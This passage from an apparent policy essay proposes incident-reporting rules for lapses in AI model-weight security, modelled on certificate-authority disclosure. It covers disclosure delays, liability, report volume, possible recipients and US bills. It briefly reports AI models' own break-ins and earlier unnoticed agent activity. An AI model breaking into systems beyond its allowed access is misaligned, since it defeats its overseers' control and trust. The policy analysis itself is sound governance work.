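Some flaws have no such stopgap. Suppose a fault in a common chip lets one program read another's memory, including any model weights stored there, and the manufacturer needs nine months to replace the chip. The developer can move its most valuable weights off the affected machines, which may mean serving fewer customers. If it leaves them there, it will want to keep the fault secret. Neither CCADB nor Mozilla limits how long a CA's report may stay confidential.

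A developer could commit to announcing, after 90 days, that it has an unresolved incident and which models are affected, unless the overseer agreed in writing to another 90 days. Software researchers often give manufacturers 90 days to repair a flaw, though the right figure for weights may be different. On the first day, the developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed report, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. However, a thief could learn from the fingerprint that something was wrong on that date. Publishing a quarterly count of sealed reports instead would reveal less. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that a reporting regime needs to count contained incidents as well as failures, and the quarterly count would supply part of that.

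The thief may also not know that anyone has seen him, and closing the account he is using would alert him. Investigators may prefer to watch him to find his other accounts and whoever he works for. This is reasonable only if he can't take the weights in the meantime. The company could replace the files he can reach with dummy ones and delay the public report while the police investigate.

The company should delay on this ground only if the police or the overseer ask in writing for a delay of a fixed length, because it always has its own reasons to prefer silence. OpenAI could not have relied on such a request after its 2023 breach, because it didn't inform the FBI.

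If the thief already has a complete copy, delaying disclosure protects only the investigation and leaves the people he might harm less time to prepare. The company should tell the government at once and the public within weeks. Police might justify a longer delay in a particular case, but only with a very good reason.

### Four objections

#### Legal liability

A company's lawyers will expect customers or shareholders to quote the report in court, so they may make it vague. Signatories to the EU's Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this would not bind an American judge. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reporting from liability.

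If a developer's reports could never be used against it, they would lack much of what gives CAs' reports their force, since Google used Entrust's own reports as grounds for dropping it. A compromise would be to protect developers that promptly report a first lapse and penalise those that hide a lapse or break a promise they made after an earlier one. Only legislators could make that protection apply in court.

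#### A reason to look less hard

The 72 hours begin when the company notices a lapse, so a company that looks less will report less. This objection is stronger for weights than for certificates, because outsiders can't search for the evidence themselves. Outsiders have had to correct the record even on AI agents' behaviour, which is more visible. *Deviant Machines* describes how data from the research lab Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to the previous November.

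The company can reduce the problem by promising regular reviews in its practice statement. Skipping a 90-day review is then a reportable lapse, whether or not the review would have found anything. An auditor can check that the reviews took place.

Staff are the other safeguard. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to give employees who manage these risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also protects them if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law. These measures would make it riskier to hide a known lapse, but they do little about a company that never builds good logs.

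#### Floods of minor reports

A large developer might break some small promise every week. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could submit spurious reports to distract regulators from real incidents. CCADB partly addresses the problem of report volume for CAs by telling readers that the content and quality of a CA's reports matter more than their number.

A developer could file a full report whenever somebody could have read, copied or changed weights without authorization, and list lesser lapses, such as a review done three days late, in a quarterly table. The table should include the number of accounts reviewed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts can't distinguish more harmful AI systems from more widely deployed ones, and a count of access lapses would be just as hard to interpret if readers didn't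 know the company's size.

#### Advantage to rivals

A rival's sales staff would quote the report to customers. Companies may respond by reporting less, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting in biological weapons control. The adapted template doesn't require any details about how a model works, so a report would expose little intellectual property. But a developer that reported alone would still suffer embarrassment that its rivals avoided, which is the best argument for making the duty apply to all large developers at once.

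Rivals would also get a warning they could use. Anthropic searched its own records and found its models' break-ins after it read about OpenAI's.

### What published proposals would keep confidential

Most proposals for AI incident reporting would give officials more information than the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reports, with narrow reporting criteria at first, and accepted that reports to the government could be confidential. SB 53, which cites that work, keeps incident reports from the public, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed.

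*Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes reports with different levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce the failure, and for courts. To protect privacy, it also prefers coded categories to narrative, with each category broad enough to cover several reports. That could work for thousands of incidents at thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies have weights this valuable, and categories broad enough to hide which of them had the lapse would tell readers almost nothing. For example, the most useful fact in the invented report, the unread mailbox, would be recorded only as "process failure".

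*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes something closer to Mozilla's arrangement for detailed controls reports. Developers would keep records and share sensitive material with investigators on request, through secure access programmes.

CAs start from the opposite default and publish a report unless doing so would create a risk. One reason to do the same for weight lapses is that few of the facts in a report identify private individuals. Another is that outsiders can apply pressure only if they know about a weakness before somebody steals the weights.

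### Who could receive the confidential version?

Browser makers have three things that a recipient of weight-security incident reports would need: the right to ask questions, staff who understand the answers, and a penalty they can impose without anyone's permission. The table shows what power each candidate recipient has now.

| Candidate | What it could do about a weight lapse now |
|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Give advice; they depend on developers' cooperation |
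| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive a report and pass it on; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU AI Office | Demand information; the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model |
| Auditors | Give an adverse opinion |
| Cloud providers | Stop running or selling the model, as far as contracts allow |
| Insurers | Raise the price of cover or refuse it |
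| Large customers | Leave, or make security a condition of the contract |

#### Public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but the chairs who drafted the EU's Code said it "does not even have regulation to enforce". American agencies are in a similar position on access to models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access before release and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

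California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. But SB 53 requires a report to include only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Such a report is closer to a CA's preliminary report than to a full one, because it doesn't have to identify a root cause or promise repairs.

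The attorney general has the more useful power, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million even if nobody was hurt. This resembles the rule that a CA must follow its own practice statement. If the invented company had put its 24-hour promise in its framework, the contractor's 40 days would probably have been a violation. But a single penalty is small, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law counts as large.

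The EU AI Office is the closest equivalent to a root program. It already receives reports of stolen weights from developers that signed the Code, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect those reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. Staffing may limit how often it uses these powers. The Code's chairs endorsed a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and called its existing staff exceptional but few.

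#### Private organisations

Cloud providers seem most like browser makers, since a few of them stand between many customers and the models. But they have a conflict of interest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude alongside their own models. A developer that reported a lapse to them would be disclosing its weaknesses to a competitor.

The lapse may also be the provider's own. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes two breaches at a company that runs AI models for others. In the first, which the company reported in early October, attackers used internal credentials to reach customers' accounts and, in some cases, partly built models. In the second, on 24 October, they broke into the cloud provider that hosted the company's servers.

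Fireworks notified the affected customers, as a supplier with customer data normally would. A chatbot company's customers have less reason to ask about weights, because stealing the weights doesn't necessarily expose their data. A government that buys a lot of AI could still ask, and could require prompt notice of lapses in its contract.

Insurers have a similar limitation, because they care about what the insured company might lose or owe, while most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on third parties. An auditor's adverse opinion has consequences only if someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires a clean one.

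*Beyond Training* argues from aviation that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators suppress reports and regulators politicise them. Root programs largely act as both regulator and investigator, though the public can take part in the questioning. After a weight-security lapse, an independent investigator such as METR could examine what happened and a public body could decide on the penalty.

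#### What Washington might add

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It also made Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, responsible for working out how developers should report breaches to the federal government. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

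Several bills would give a federal recipient real power:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, so it might miss the theft of an unreleased model.
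- Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would send major incidents to the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, a launch would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations.

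If the recipient of a report could only order a shutdown, it would probably do nothing about a lapse as small as a contractor's forgotten account. Browser makers have used a milder penalty, rejecting a CA's new certificates while still accepting its old ones. The equivalent for AI would be to stop a developer from launching new models until it had fixed its security, while its existing services kept running. The American AI Security Act comes closest to this, although it focuses more on what a model can do than on who can steal it.

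None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and have promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form of any AI legislation is still unclear.
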